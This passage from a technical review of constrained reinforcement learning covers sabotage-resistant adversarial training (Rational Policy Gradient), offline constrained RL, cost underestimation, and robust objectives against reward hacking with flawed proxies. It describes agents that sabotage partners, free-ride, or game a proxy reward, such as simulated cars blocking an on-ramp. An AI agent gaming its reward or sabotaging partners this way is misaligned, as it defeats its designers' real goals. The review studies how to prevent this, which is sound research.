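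*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) gives an algorithm that could in principle handle the Lagrangian. It would take gradient steps on both the partner ν and the policy π, with a penalty of λ times the regret of π with ν, so it would not need a separate search over partners. Setting λ to C/δ, where C is twice the objective's largest absolute value, keeps the regret of an exact solution below δ. In the table game C is 2, so a λ of 200 keeps that regret below 0.01. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to λ, and every round needs a nearly optimal response to the current partner.

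### A gap in the definition

In some games the rationality constraint excludes no policies. For example, if one cook blocks the plate dispenser for the whole episode, the score stays at zero whatever the other cook does. Every policy is then a best response to that cook, so a policy that also blocks the dispenser satisfies the constraint, even though the constraint was meant to exclude such sabotage.

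The same happens in STORM, another of the paper's environments. Two agents collect red and green coins and earn a reward when they meet and present the same colour. If the partner never collects a coin, every policy earns zero, so all of them are best responses.

One fix would be to require a best response to a partner who takes every action with at least some small probability. Such a partner sometimes leaves the dispenser free, so a cook who helps earns more than one who blocks it. But if that partner very rarely does anything useful, the blocker's regret is tiny and the multiplier must again be very large.

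The table game has no such gap, because the column player's choice matters in both rows. In Overcooked and STORM, only the way the algorithm trains its agents can prevent sabotage.

### Rational Policy Gradient

Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), gives each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to earn reward. The manipulator is trained on the adversarial objective, such as lowering the victim's return, but can affect that objective only by changing what the adversary learns.

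1. Copy the adversary and let the copy take a few gradient steps towards a best response to the manipulator.
2. Play the updated copy with the victim and measure the adversarial objective.
3. Change the manipulator in the direction that would have improved this result, by differentiating through the copy's learning steps.
4. Give the real adversary one ordinary gradient step towards a best response to the new manipulator.

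After training, the manipulator is no longer needed. If the victim is also learning, it simply maximises its own return and has no manipulator.

The third step uses opponent shaping, a technique for influencing how another agent learns. If θ are the adversary's parameters and φ the manipulator's, one learning step gives

θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of U(θ, φ) with respect to θ).

The manipulator needs the gradient of the objective at θ′ with respect to φ. This gradient depends on how the adversary's gradient changes with φ, which is a second derivative.

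In the table game, suppose the victim plays B and the adversary starts with equal probabilities on all three columns. If the manipulator plays A more often, E becomes less rewarding for the adversary, and C and D become more rewarding. Since E helps the victim most, the manipulator moves towards always playing A. The adversary ends up playing C, and the victim's payoff is 0. The manipulator would prefer D, but no choice of row makes D the adversary's best response.

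The adversary may take a long time to learn to play C. Against a partner who always plays A, the first steps raise the probability of D, because its payoff of 0.9 is above the average. Once the adversary has stopped playing E, the probability of D falls slowly, because D's payoff is only 0.1 below C's. With plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.01, which the paper uses for such games, an adversary that starts by playing C and D equally often needs about 6,600 updates to cut D to 10%. Lauffer and colleagues rescale the advantages, which should speed this up.

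RPG therefore treats the constraint locally. It requires each update to move the adversary's policy towards a best response to the current manipulator, without checking whether the policy is a best response to any partner. CPO also relies on information near the current policy, but it measures its constraint after each update, whereas RPG never measures g. If the manipulator keeps changing, the adversary may never reach a best response to it. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee that RPG converges to rational policies.

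A partial check would take fairly little compute. The regret with any one partner is an upper bound on g, so a tester could freeze the manipulator, train a fresh agent with it, and compare that agent's return with the adversary's. A small difference would be evidence of rationality if the fresh agent was close to optimal and the manipulator did not make every policy earn the same return.

This local training also helps with the gap in the definition. If a manipulator makes the task impossible, the adversary gets the same reward whatever it does, so it can't learn to sabotage from that manipulator.

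Lauffer and colleagues add one more safeguard, partner-play, in which the adversary spends a share of its training (10% in Overcooked and 15% in STORM) earning reward with the agents it will later meet. Otherwise, the manipulator could do damage just by keeping the adversary in unfamiliar situations. If the share is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

### Results in Overcooked and STORM

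The clearest comparison comes from cramped room, a small Overcooked kitchen. CoMeDi is an earlier method that tries to prevent sabotage.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

The agents from the first two methods score almost nothing in cross-play because they block the plate dispenser. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that RPG prevents sabotage and that cramped room allows very little real diversity. The first conclusion convincingly describes how the agents behave. It is less clear how much of the 240 comes from the manipulators, since partner-play also trains the agents to cooperate with each other.

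The second conclusion conflicts with another result from the same kitchen. Lauffer and colleagues used RPG to attack a fixed policy that scored 240 in self-play, and its score fell to 4.6. The fixed policy had learned to move clockwise around its partner, but the adversary moved counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Moving counterclockwise is a sensible convention, so two policies can fail together in this kitchen without either one sabotaging the task.

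In STORM, the manipulators led the two agents to collect different colours. When these agents met, they first picked up mismatched coins, then adapted and still earned part of the reward. CoMeDi drove the cross-play reward to zero. When Lauffer and colleagues added a square that reduced each agent's reward by 0.1 for every step either agent stood on it, CoMeDi's agents learned to use it against each other, while RPG's agents avoided it.

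Another test measured robustness in a version of STORM where agents cannot see their partner's position. Both attacks in the table use RPG. The first minimises the victim's return. The second searches for a partner with whom the victim does much worse than another trained agent does. PAIRED, an existing training method, uses the same comparison.

| How the victim trained | Return in training | Under the first attack | Under the second attack |
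|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

An attack without RPG reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins. This makes all the victims look equally weak, whereas the RPG attacks reveal differences between them. Adding RPG also fixed adversarial training, which had failed completely without it, and gave PAIRED the best worst-case result in the table.

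However, the first attack missed a large weakness in the self-play victim, which scored 0.96 under that attack but only 0.16 under the second. The first attack minimises the victim's return, so it should have been at least as damaging as the second if its search had worked. The scores are therefore only upper limits on the victims' worst-case returns with rational partners. Adversarial diversity with RPG, which did very well in Overcooked, was barely more robust than self-play under the second attack.

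RPG did better at cooperating with unfamiliar partners. In forced coordination, a layout where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, its agents scored almost perfectly as the receiving cook with partners trained with every method. Two groups of self-play agents, which differed only in how strongly training rewarded randomness, could not work together at all. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, RPG did about as well as self-play or better.

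The manipulators make training slower. Adversarial diversity doubles the training time because it has twice as many agents, and RPG multiplies that by about three. This overhead grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents and does not depend on the size of the game. Estimates of the second derivatives are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of episodes. Lauffer and colleagues also avoided PPO because its clipping might interfere with these derivatives.

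The learning rates also need tuning. In STORM, the manipulator's learning rate was 80 times the adversary's so that it could influence the adversary's learning quickly enough. Having the manipulator look further ahead can replace some of this tuning, but each update then takes more computation. In rock-paper-scissors, adversarial training with RPG stopped cycling only when the manipulator looked more than about eight learning steps ahead.

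### Other ways to prevent sabotage

Earlier methods tried to stop agents from recognising when they were in cross-play. An agent that minimises cross-play rewards can learn a "handshake", an early action that identifies its usual partner, and sabotage the task when the other player doesn't respond correctly. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues list avoiding sabotage as one sign of a reasonable policy. Their method trains agents on situations that could equally well have come from self-play or cross-play.

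*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced CoMeDi, points out that this fails when cross-play produces observations that are impossible in self-play. CoMeDi mixes actions from self-play and cross-play until a random moment, then switches to self-play and rewards the agents for cooperating from there. This gives agents a reason to cooperate even in states that self-play alone wouldn't reach.

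Lauffer and colleagues show that confusion does not fully explain why adversarial diversity prefers D. It still prefers D in the table game, which has only one decision and no observations to disguise.

Confusion can greatly reduce sabotage in longer tasks. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) tested eight agents on a task in which two players must meet at one of four points, and leaving the area ends the episode. They counted early endings in cross-play as sabotage. The rate was 59% for LIPO, which simply minimises cross-play rewards, 9% for CoMeDi and 1.1% for their own method, XPM-Sim. XPM-Sim uses a model of the environment to start self-play episodes from states that agents reached in cross-play.

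Loo and colleagues measured diversity in Overcooked by the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. In the cramped room layout, agents from the learned-model version of their method served 10.23 dishes in self-play and 0.43 in cross-play. They interpreted this gap as evidence that the agents had learned competent but incompatible conventions. The results from Lauffer and colleagues suggest that some of the gap could be due to sabotage, and the scores alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

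Preventing sabotage may also matter less when the agents serve only as training partners. An agent trained with LIPO's population served an average of 5.66 dishes across five kitchens and three groups of unfamiliar partners. An agent trained with CoMeDi's population served 5.11, although CoMeDi's agents had sabotaged far less in the meeting task. Loo and colleagues' own method averaged 5.80.

Other methods restrict the adversary directly. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) trains a generative model on cooperative policies, freezes it, and lets the adversary choose only among partners the model can produce. This avoids the search for best responses, but the adversary cannot find a rational convention that the model never learned. *ROTATE* (2025) looks for competent teammates with whom the current agent has high regret. It trains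 a new teammate and a new best response from scratch in every round, which takes a lot of computation, and errors in that training can bias the regret estimates.

Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), from *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026), limits how far the adversary can move from the partner's current policy. The adversary incurs a penalty of 1/τ times the KL divergence between its policy and the partner's. As with the KL budget on transitions, the adversary multiplies the partner's probability of each action by exp(−τ × payoff), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

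In the table game, suppose the agent plays B and its partner plays E 98% of the time, C 1% and D 1%. The adversary then plays D about 7% of the time at τ = 1 and almost always at τ = 10. SRPO therefore limits sabotage but doesn't rule it out, and the right τ depends on the scale of the rewards. If the partner never plays C, the adversary can't play it either, even though C is rational.

SRPO is nevertheless simple enough to use with large models. Qu and colleagues tested it on pairs of language models that debate school mathematics problems. In all six pairings of different models, it raised the share of problems that both models answered correctly by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points compared with ordinary training. It also reduced free-riding, in which one agent leaves the work to the other. In a version of Overcooked that penalizes moving, ordinary training produced free-riding in all 30 runs,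 while agents trained with SRPO shared the work.

L-BRDiv, from *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023), learns Lagrange multipliers to generate teammates. It maximises self-play returns and requires each teammate to earn more with its own best response than with the best responses to other teammates. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) sets the required gap at 0.1. Playing every pair together is enough to check these constraints, so no search over unknown partners is necessary.

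The fixed gap also removes some of the incentive for sabotage. In the table game, (A, C) and (B, E) already exceed the gap, so L-BRDiv gains nothing by replacing C with D. But the constraints require diversity even in a game that has none. In another game from Lauffer and colleagues, column E earns 1 with either row, while C and D each earn 0.9 with one row and 0 with the other, so only E is rational. To create a gap of 0.1 between two pairs, each column player must choose an irrational column at least one-ninth of the time.

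## Checking a constraint from data that other policies collected

Rational Policy Gradient and the other methods so far can run their policies during training, at least in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed log that another policy produced, such as records of human drivers, and nobody runs the learned policy until training ends. Designers choose this setting when experiments are costly or dangerous, as in health care.

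The primal-dual loop still needs the current policy's constraint value each time it changes λ. If the logged data contains few examples of what that policy does, the estimate of this value is little better than a guess. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes multiplier updates as effective online but facing significant challenges offline.

### Five trips without an accident

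Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver by a level corridor, for a reward of 6, or by a steep ramp, for a reward of 10. At most 5% of trips may end in an accident. A log of past trips contains 1,000 corridor trips with 20 accidents and five ramp trips with none. The corridor's true accident rate is 2%, as the log suggests, but the ramp's is 20%. At that rate, there is about a one-in-three chance of making five ramp trips without an accident.

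The best feasible policy uses the ramp on one trip in six, and the correct multiplier is about 22. The table shows the loop starting at that policy and continuing as the robot uses the ramp more. The step size is 100.

| Chance of using the ramp | Accident rate estimated from the log | True accident rate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.7% | 5% | −3.3 |
| 1/2 | 1% | 11% | −4 |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | −5 |

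The further the policy moves towards the ramp, the safer the policy looks and the faster λ falls. Starting with a larger λ would not help, because the ramp has both a higher reward and fewer recorded accidents, so the robot prefers it at every λ. If the robot could try the ramp, it would typically have an accident within a few trips, which would correct the estimate, but the error stays when training is offline because the robot can't try it.

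Optimisation also tends to select actions with such errors. If the log contained ten actions as risky as the ramp, each with five trips, there would be a 98% chance that at least one looked accident-free, and the policy would favour it. Some logs contain no accidents. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies that case and gives the agent a description of the constraint along with the safe data.

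### Pessimism as a worst case

The usual remedy is pessimism, or assuming the worst case consistent with the data. After five accident-free trips on the ramp, we can say with 95% confidence only that its accident rate is below 45%. For the corridor, the upper limit is 2.9%. A robot that plans with these limits uses the ramp on about 5% of trips. The robot's true accident rate is 2.9%, and its return is 6.2, compared with 6.67 for the best feasible policy. Bringing the ramp's upper limit below 5% would take 59 accident-free ramp trips.

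Pessimism is a worst-case objective in which the uncertainty set contains every model that the log has not ruled out. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, defines it as doing well under the worst estimate in such a set. A common shortcut subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each state and action that is larger where the estimate is less certain. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with online learning, where algorithms often add a bonus for uncertainty so that the agent collects the missing data.

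Pessimism greatly reduces how much the log has to cover. To measure how well the log covers a policy, we divide the share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair by that pair's share of the log, and take the largest ratio. In the example, the ramp makes up 5 of the 1,005 logged trips, so the ratio is about 1 for a robot that always uses the corridor, 33.5 for the best feasible policy and 201 for a robot that always uses the ramp. Full coverage requires this ratio to be bounded for every policy, while partial coverage requires a bound for only one good policy.

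Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, prove that partial coverage is enough for a pessimistic algorithm if its class of models includes the true one. When there is no constraint, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest lower limit on its return. That policy's true return is at least its lower limit, which is at least the lower limit of any other policy. So it can fall short of a well-covered policy only by the uncertainty about the well-covered policy. An algorithm that relies on its best estimates can lose far more because, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, it is exposed to the largest error on any action.

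A constraint weakens this argument. In the example, the best feasible policy has a pessimistic accident rate of 9.9%, so the algorithm rejects it. The comparison then holds only for policies that satisfy the constraint by a large enough margin. If the return and the constraint each have their own worst model, the problem becomes a robust constrained problem, which can have a duality gap like the docking robot's.

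### Reweighting the log

In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, Hong and Tewari (2025) aim to keep the multiplier without requiring full data coverage. The ordinary Lagrangian loop may go through hundreds of policies before it reaches a good one, and the logged data must cover all of them, even if the final policy stays close to the data.

Their method searches over occupancy measures instead. Let μ_D(s, a) be the share of the log that each state and action makes up, and let w(s, a) = μ(s, a)/μ_D(s, a) be the weight that turns the log into the occupancy measure μ. For a constraint on a second reward r₁, the value is then

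average of w(s, a) r₁(s, a) over the log.

The algorithm can compute this for any set of weights without running or evaluating a policy. It also caps the weights at C*, the coverage ratio of an optimal policy, which keeps the search close to the behavior in the data. In the ramp example, a cap of 33.5 stops the robot from using the ramp on more than one trip in six. But the designer has to know C*, which depends on the unknown optimal policy. If the designer set the cap at 100 instead, the robot could use the ramp on half its trips, with an accident rate of 11%.

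The weights w must also satisfy the balance equations, or they describe visits that no policy could produce. The Lagrangian enforces these equations with one more multiplier per state, V(s), which acts as a value function. In a large problem, both w and V must come from limited families of functions, such as those a neural network can represent, and this restriction can produce false solutions.

Hong and Tewari give an example with γ = 0.5. From the start, the agent reaches either a room worth 2 or a junction that is also worth 2 if the agent goes left there. Going right at the start leads to the junction three times in four. In the false solution, the agent goes right at the start, but all later time is counted as spent in the room, as if the agent never reached the junction. The solution therefore specifies no action at the junction, so the agent acts at random there and earns 0.81 overall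 instead of 1. The balance equations rule out this solution, but the example allows only one function V, which does not penalise the mistake.

Earlier work removed false solutions by penalizing moves away from the data, but the amount of data needed to reach an error of ε then grew like 1/ε⁴. Hong and Tewari instead assume that the family for V contains every policy's value function. At a solution where changing w or V alone gives no improvement, the Lagrangian is at least the best policy's return, because the best weights are among the choices for w. It is also at most the true return of the policy that w describes, because that policy's value function is among the choices for V. That policy must therefore be optimal.

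Turning weights into action probabilities normally requires μ_D, which nobody knows exactly. The final algorithm avoids needing μ_D by treating the policy as a separate variable and replacing V(s) with a value Q(s, a) for each action.

1. Adjust the weights to raise the estimated Lagrangian.
2. Make actions with higher Q more likely.
3. Choose the Q that lowers the Lagrangian most.
4. Put all of λ's allowed total on the constraint that the weighted log violates most, or set λ to zero if it violates none.

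The fourth step checks the weights rather than the policy from the second step, so the log doesn't have to cover that policy. At the end, the algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from all the rounds.

The theorem states that the drawn policy is within ε of the best return and of every floor, on average over the draw, once the log has about

(C*)²/((1 − γ)² ε²)

transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. (It prints the floors without the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the problem statement, which looks like a misprint.) Reaching an error of one percentage point in the ramp example would take about 11 million trips, even with every other factor set to 1. The theorem is therefore no protection with a log of 1,005 trips. A known lower bound grows with C* instead of its square, so a better algorithm might need far less data.

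The log needs to cover only one optimal policy, but other assumptions remain. The transitions must be independent draws, whereas real logs consist of whole runs. The designer must know both C* and the margin in Slater's condition, which limits λ. The family for Q must represent the values of every policy, including those the log does not cover. Hong and Tewari leave open whether representing the values of a single policy would be enough. Their earlier paper, *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024), reached the same 1/ε² rate under partial coverage for problems with a known linear structure.

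This approach has worked less well in practice than in theory. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that methods that estimate such corrections to the data have not performed strongly in earlier offline safety benchmarks. Many methods keep the policy as the main variable and limit its distance from the policy that collected the data, as in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026). Unlike CPO's trust region, this limit stays centered on the data-collecting policy as the learned policy improves.

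### Why deep learning underestimates costs

Off-policy learning falls between running every policy afresh and never running any. The agent keeps acting but trains mostly on stored data from its earlier policies, so it needs much less interaction. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ordinary multiplier method trained this way underestimates costs and violates its constraint, which is a ceiling d on an expected cost C.

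The underestimate arises even when the errors average zero. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, the estimated cost of its choice averages 9. The training target for the previous state includes this low estimate, so the bias accumulates. If picking the lower estimate took 1 off the next state's estimated cost at every update, the total bias would reach 99 at γ = 0.99.

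Such errors matter less for rewards. If every reward estimate is too low by the same amount, the actions keep their order and the policy doesn't change. But the multiplier rises or falls depending on whether the estimated cost is above or below a fixed ceiling, so a small error near the ceiling can move it in the wrong direction.

CAL, the method from Wu and colleagues, trains four to six cost networks on the same data from different starting weights. Its cost estimate is the average of their predictions plus k times the standard deviation, with k = 0.5 in nearly all tasks. If four networks predict 18, 22, 24 and 28, the average is 23 and the estimate is 24.8. The policy just passes if the ceiling is 25, but with k = 2 the estimate would be 30.2 and the policy would fail.

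This mild pessimism works only if the networks disagree where they are wrong. Networks trained on five clean ramp trips could all predict a cost near zero. Something similar happened in PointButton2, a Safety Gym task with rare costs, where the cautious estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. Still, with k = 0, CAL never settled on a feasible policy in that task or in CarButton1.

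### A penalty that bends the Lagrangian

The safety margin shrinks the set of policies that CAL accepts, which can reduce its reward. To recover some of this, CAL adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the ceiling:

J(π) − λ(C − d) − (c/2)(C − d)².

Here C is the cautious estimate. If the cost is so far below the ceiling that d − C is at least λ/c, CAL drops both penalties and maximises reward alone. The policy is updated as if λ were λ + c(C − d), or zero if that is negative. With λ = 5 and c = 10, a cost 0.3 above the ceiling gives an effective weight of 8, and a cost 0.3 below gives 2. Like the current-violation term that Stooke and colleagues add, the penalty responds immediately.

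Wu and colleagues call this local policy convexification because a large enough c gives the problem the right curvature around a locally best policy. In the docking robot example, no λ alone selects the best feasible policy. The Lagrangian's upward curvature at that policy, measured against guaranteed charging, is about 4.5, and the new term subtracts c from it. With λ = 2.48 and c = 10, that policy becomes the highest point of the whole curve, and the duality gap no longer matters. The algorithm would still have to measure the worst-case charging accurately.

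The proof for CAL shows that oscillations die down near a local optimum if c is large enough. It assumes continuous updates and standard curvature conditions, and it applies to the estimated cost, not the true one. As the policy settles, new data accumulate around it, the networks' estimates move closer together and the safety margin shrinks. In tests on two tasks, the differences between the networks' estimates fell towards zero and the cautious estimate approached the true cost, which Wu and colleagues measured by running the policy for 100 episodes. The right c ranged from 10 in most tasks to 1,000 in HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

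On Safety Gym and on robots with speed limits, CAL did better than three other off-policy methods when data were scarce. It also matched the reward of methods that learn only from fresh runs, using far fewer samples than the 5 million each of them had. None of those methods satisfied the constraint on every task. CAL typically makes 20 updates per step of experience. Giving the other off-policy methods more updates raised their reward but did not help them satisfy the constraint.

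A trial on a real advertising platform came closer to the offline setting because the bidding policy could change only once a week. The trial produced 204.8 million records for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The aim was to maximise advertisers' payments while meeting each one's target return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL scored 226 on a normalised payment scale, while the rival with the highest payments scored 96. Their violation rates were 17.3% and 19.5% respectively, so CAL was still far from satisfying the constraint.

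### What followed CAL

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes two successors. MICE stores unsafe states and adds an artificial cost around them. ORAC keeps CAL's squared penalty and explores actions that might have high reward and low cost, but does not limit the cost of exploring. The paper's own method, COX-Q, shortens exploratory steps when the expected cost would exceed the ceiling. It also predicts a whole distribution of costs and, in some tasks, discards the lowest predictions to counter the underestimate.

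The comparison used simulated driving, with one training run per method and 2,000 test drives per scenario. SAC-Lag is an ordinary off-policy multiplier method, and the ORAC version here uses COX-Q's cost networks. The last column shows the number of collisions and road departures during training.

| Method | Collisions, overtaking | Collisions, intersection | Collisions, T-junction | Unsafe events in training |
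|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 194 | 33 | 55 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had the best test results overall, because ORAC ran out of time in 887 of its overtaking drives. CAL was the safest during training, although it made only one update per step here. On navigation tasks with rare costs, COX-Q's exploration rule made little difference, and costs were again underestimated early in training. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, more than exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

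### One multiplier for every state

Human corrections are another source of data that the current policy did not collect. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) train robot arms while an operator watches and takes over when necessary. People give good guidance in some states and poor guidance in others. For example, operators pick up a decorative knot in much the same way every time, but their movements vary when they try to hang it on a small hook.

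Their method, SiLRI, fits a normal distribution to the operator's actions in each state, with average β(s) and spread σ(s). It then requires the robot's action π(s) to satisfy

‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1.

The limit is tighter in states where the operator acts more consistently. It is easier to check than an expected cost because it compares two actions in one state and does not depend on what happens later. But the robot also reaches states where nobody has intervened, and there β and σ are extrapolations.

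A separate network supplies a multiplier λ(s) for each state, and the policy minimises

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (1 + λ(s)),

where Q estimates the return. At λ(s) = 0 the robot relies on its own estimates, and at λ(s) = 3 imitation has three times the weight of the return. Per-state multipliers can grow very large, so their network learns at a hundredth of the speed of the others. In the cabinet-opening task, the average multiplier quickly rose above 1 and later settled around 0.3.

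Low spread shows that an operator is consistent, but the operator can still be wrong. If operators repeat the same mistake, SiLRI keeps the robot close to it. The fitted spread can also shrink too far during training, so Zhao and colleagues update the operator model only once every 50 new samples.

In tests on eight tasks with two robot arms, SiLRI started from 20 demonstrations per task and reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL took. HIL-SERL is a leading method that mixes human and robot data without an imitation penalty. The next table gives successes in 15 trials, first in normal conditions and then when someone moved the object during the attempt. HG-DAgger only imitates the operator, and ConRFT uses a fixed imitation weight.

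| Method | Close bin | Push T-shaped block | Hang knot | Pick up spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 14 → 1 | 8 → 4 | 8 → 4 | 13 → 4 |
| HIL-SERL | 14 → 5 | 4 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 4 |
| ConRFT | 15 → 7 | 7 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 13 → 9 |
| SiLRI | 15 → 14 | 10 → 7 | 15 → 8 | 13 → 12 |

SiLRI was best or tied for best in every column, with a large lead when the object moved. With the moved knot, it failed mainly because the gripper, the only part that learned by imitation alone, didn't close. SiLRI took about an hour of training to learn to hang the knot, which a person new to the controls can learn in a few minutes.

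In another test, on closing the bin, a fixed imitation weight of 0.5 worked as well as SiLRI at first, but its success rate fell as more poor interventions entered the data. Removing imitation delayed learning by about 13 minutes. These results support a weight that adapts during training. None of the tests used a single learned multiplier for all states, so they do not show how much SiLRI gains from having a separate multiplier for each state.

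## Guarding against every reward consistent with a flawed proxy

The methods so far mostly take the reward and the costs as given. Often a designer can only write down a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. A policy that maximises the proxy can do badly on the real goal, which researchers call reward hacking. In one traffic simulation, the designer wants short journeys and rewards a few self-driving cars for high average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramp, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the drivers on the ramp never arrive.

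In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that average speed looks like a good proxy because it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some reference policy visits. Here the reference policy imitates human drivers, and among human drivers higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But people almost never park across a ramp, so the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward when a car does. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

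The proposed remedy, ORPO, maximises the proxy minus a penalty on the distance between the new policy's occupancy measure and the reference policy's. Language-model training usually penalises changes in action probabilities instead, but small changes in those can greatly change which states the policy reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, for example, slightly lower doses in every state lead to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in action probabilities gave a true reward of −74,800 in that simulation, worse than the reference policy's −72,600. ORPO reached −47,600, and training without a penalty ended at −599,000.

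*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) turns the definition into a worst-case problem. The agent knows the proxy, the reference policy and the correlation r. An adversary picks any reward whose correlation with the proxy is r under the reference policy, and the agent tries to do well on whichever reward the adversary picks.

### The worst reward in closed form

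Both papers multiply occupancy measures by 1 − γ so that they sum to one, which makes a return the average reward per step. Let p(s, a) be the proxy, shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward R can be given the same mean and standard deviation, because shifting and rescaling it does not change which policy is best.

Let L(s, a) = μ(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a) be the density ratio, which is how much more often the new policy visits a state and action than the reference does. Writing E for an average over the reference's visits, the adversary's problem is

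minimise E[L R] subject to E[R] = 0, E[R²] = 1 and E[R p] = r.

With multipliers λ₁ on the correlation, λ₂ on the mean and λ₃ on the variance, the Lagrangian is

E[L R − λ₁ R p − λ₂ R − λ₃ R²] + λ₁ r + λ₃.

Setting its derivative to zero for each state and action gives R = (L − λ₁ p − λ₂)/(2λ₃). The three constraints then determine the multipliers in terms of two numbers. One is a = E[L p], the new policy's gain on the normalised proxy. The other is the chi-squared divergence χ² = E[L²] − 1, which measures how far its occupancy measure is from the reference's. The solution is λ₂ = 1, λ₁ = a − 2rλ₃ and λ₃ = −½ √(χ² − a²)/√(1 − r²), so the worst reward is

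R = r p − √(1 − r²) (L − 1 − a p)/√(χ² − a²).

The correlation forces the adversary to keep the first term. The second lowers the reward wherever the new policy goes more often than its proxy gain can account for. Averaging R over the new policy's visits gives the guaranteed value:

r a − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − a²).

This agrees with the paper's objective. The paper's appendix misplaces a factor in one intermediate step but ends with the right formula. The variance constraint makes the adversary's set non-convex, so the standard theorem on duality gaps does not apply. However, allowing any variance up to 1 would make the set convex without changing the solution, because the adversary's objective is linear and it would still choose a variance of 1.

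Suppose r = 0.8 and a policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy, so a = 1. If χ² = 2, the guaranteed value is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If χ² = 5, it is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4. The two policies score the same on the proxy, but the second differs more from the reference. The reference has a = 0 and χ² = 0, so its value is 0, and a positive value guarantees an improvement over it. With r = 0.8 and a = 1, the guaranteed value is 0 when χ² ≈ 2.78.

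Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a lower bound on the improvement, (a − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r, which gives 0.19 and −0.43 for the same two policies. Both formulas are positive exactly when a is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²), so they certify the same policies as improvements, although Liu and colleagues describe the older guarantee as weak. The bounds differ more for policies that neither can certify. With r = 0.3 and a policy far from the reference, the older bound is about three times as negative.

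Both formulas can also fail to certify a policy that improves the true reward. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy beats the reference on both the proxy and the true reward, yet their bound never rises above zero. The exact formula has the same sign as the bound, so it cannot certify that policy either.

An exact solution to the max-min problem always has a guaranteed value of at least 0, because mixing a policy of negative value with the reference improves it. Suppose the agent follows such a policy in a fraction t of episodes and the reference in the rest. This blends the two occupancy measures and multiplies both a and the square root of χ² by t, so the guaranteed value is also multiplied by t. At t = 0.5, the policy with value −0.4 becomes one with value −0.2.

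### Squared ratios and rare states

Here the adversary's search takes no computation, but the formula needs χ², which is hard to measure because the average of L² can depend almost entirely on states that the reference rarely visits. Suppose the reference spends 0.01% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 2%. The ratio is 200, and this one state adds 0.02²/0.0001 = 4 to χ² but only 0.11 to the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² because it rises sharply when a policy moves into states that the reference rarely visits.

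A sample of 1,000 reference steps has a 90% chance of missing that state, in which case an estimate based on counts is infinite. If the state does appear, its estimated frequency is at least 0.1%, so its estimated contribution is at most 0.4 instead of 4. When the true χ² is 5, the estimate could then be 1.4. With r = 0.8 and a = 1, the policy would appear to guarantee 0.42 when it really guarantees −0.4.

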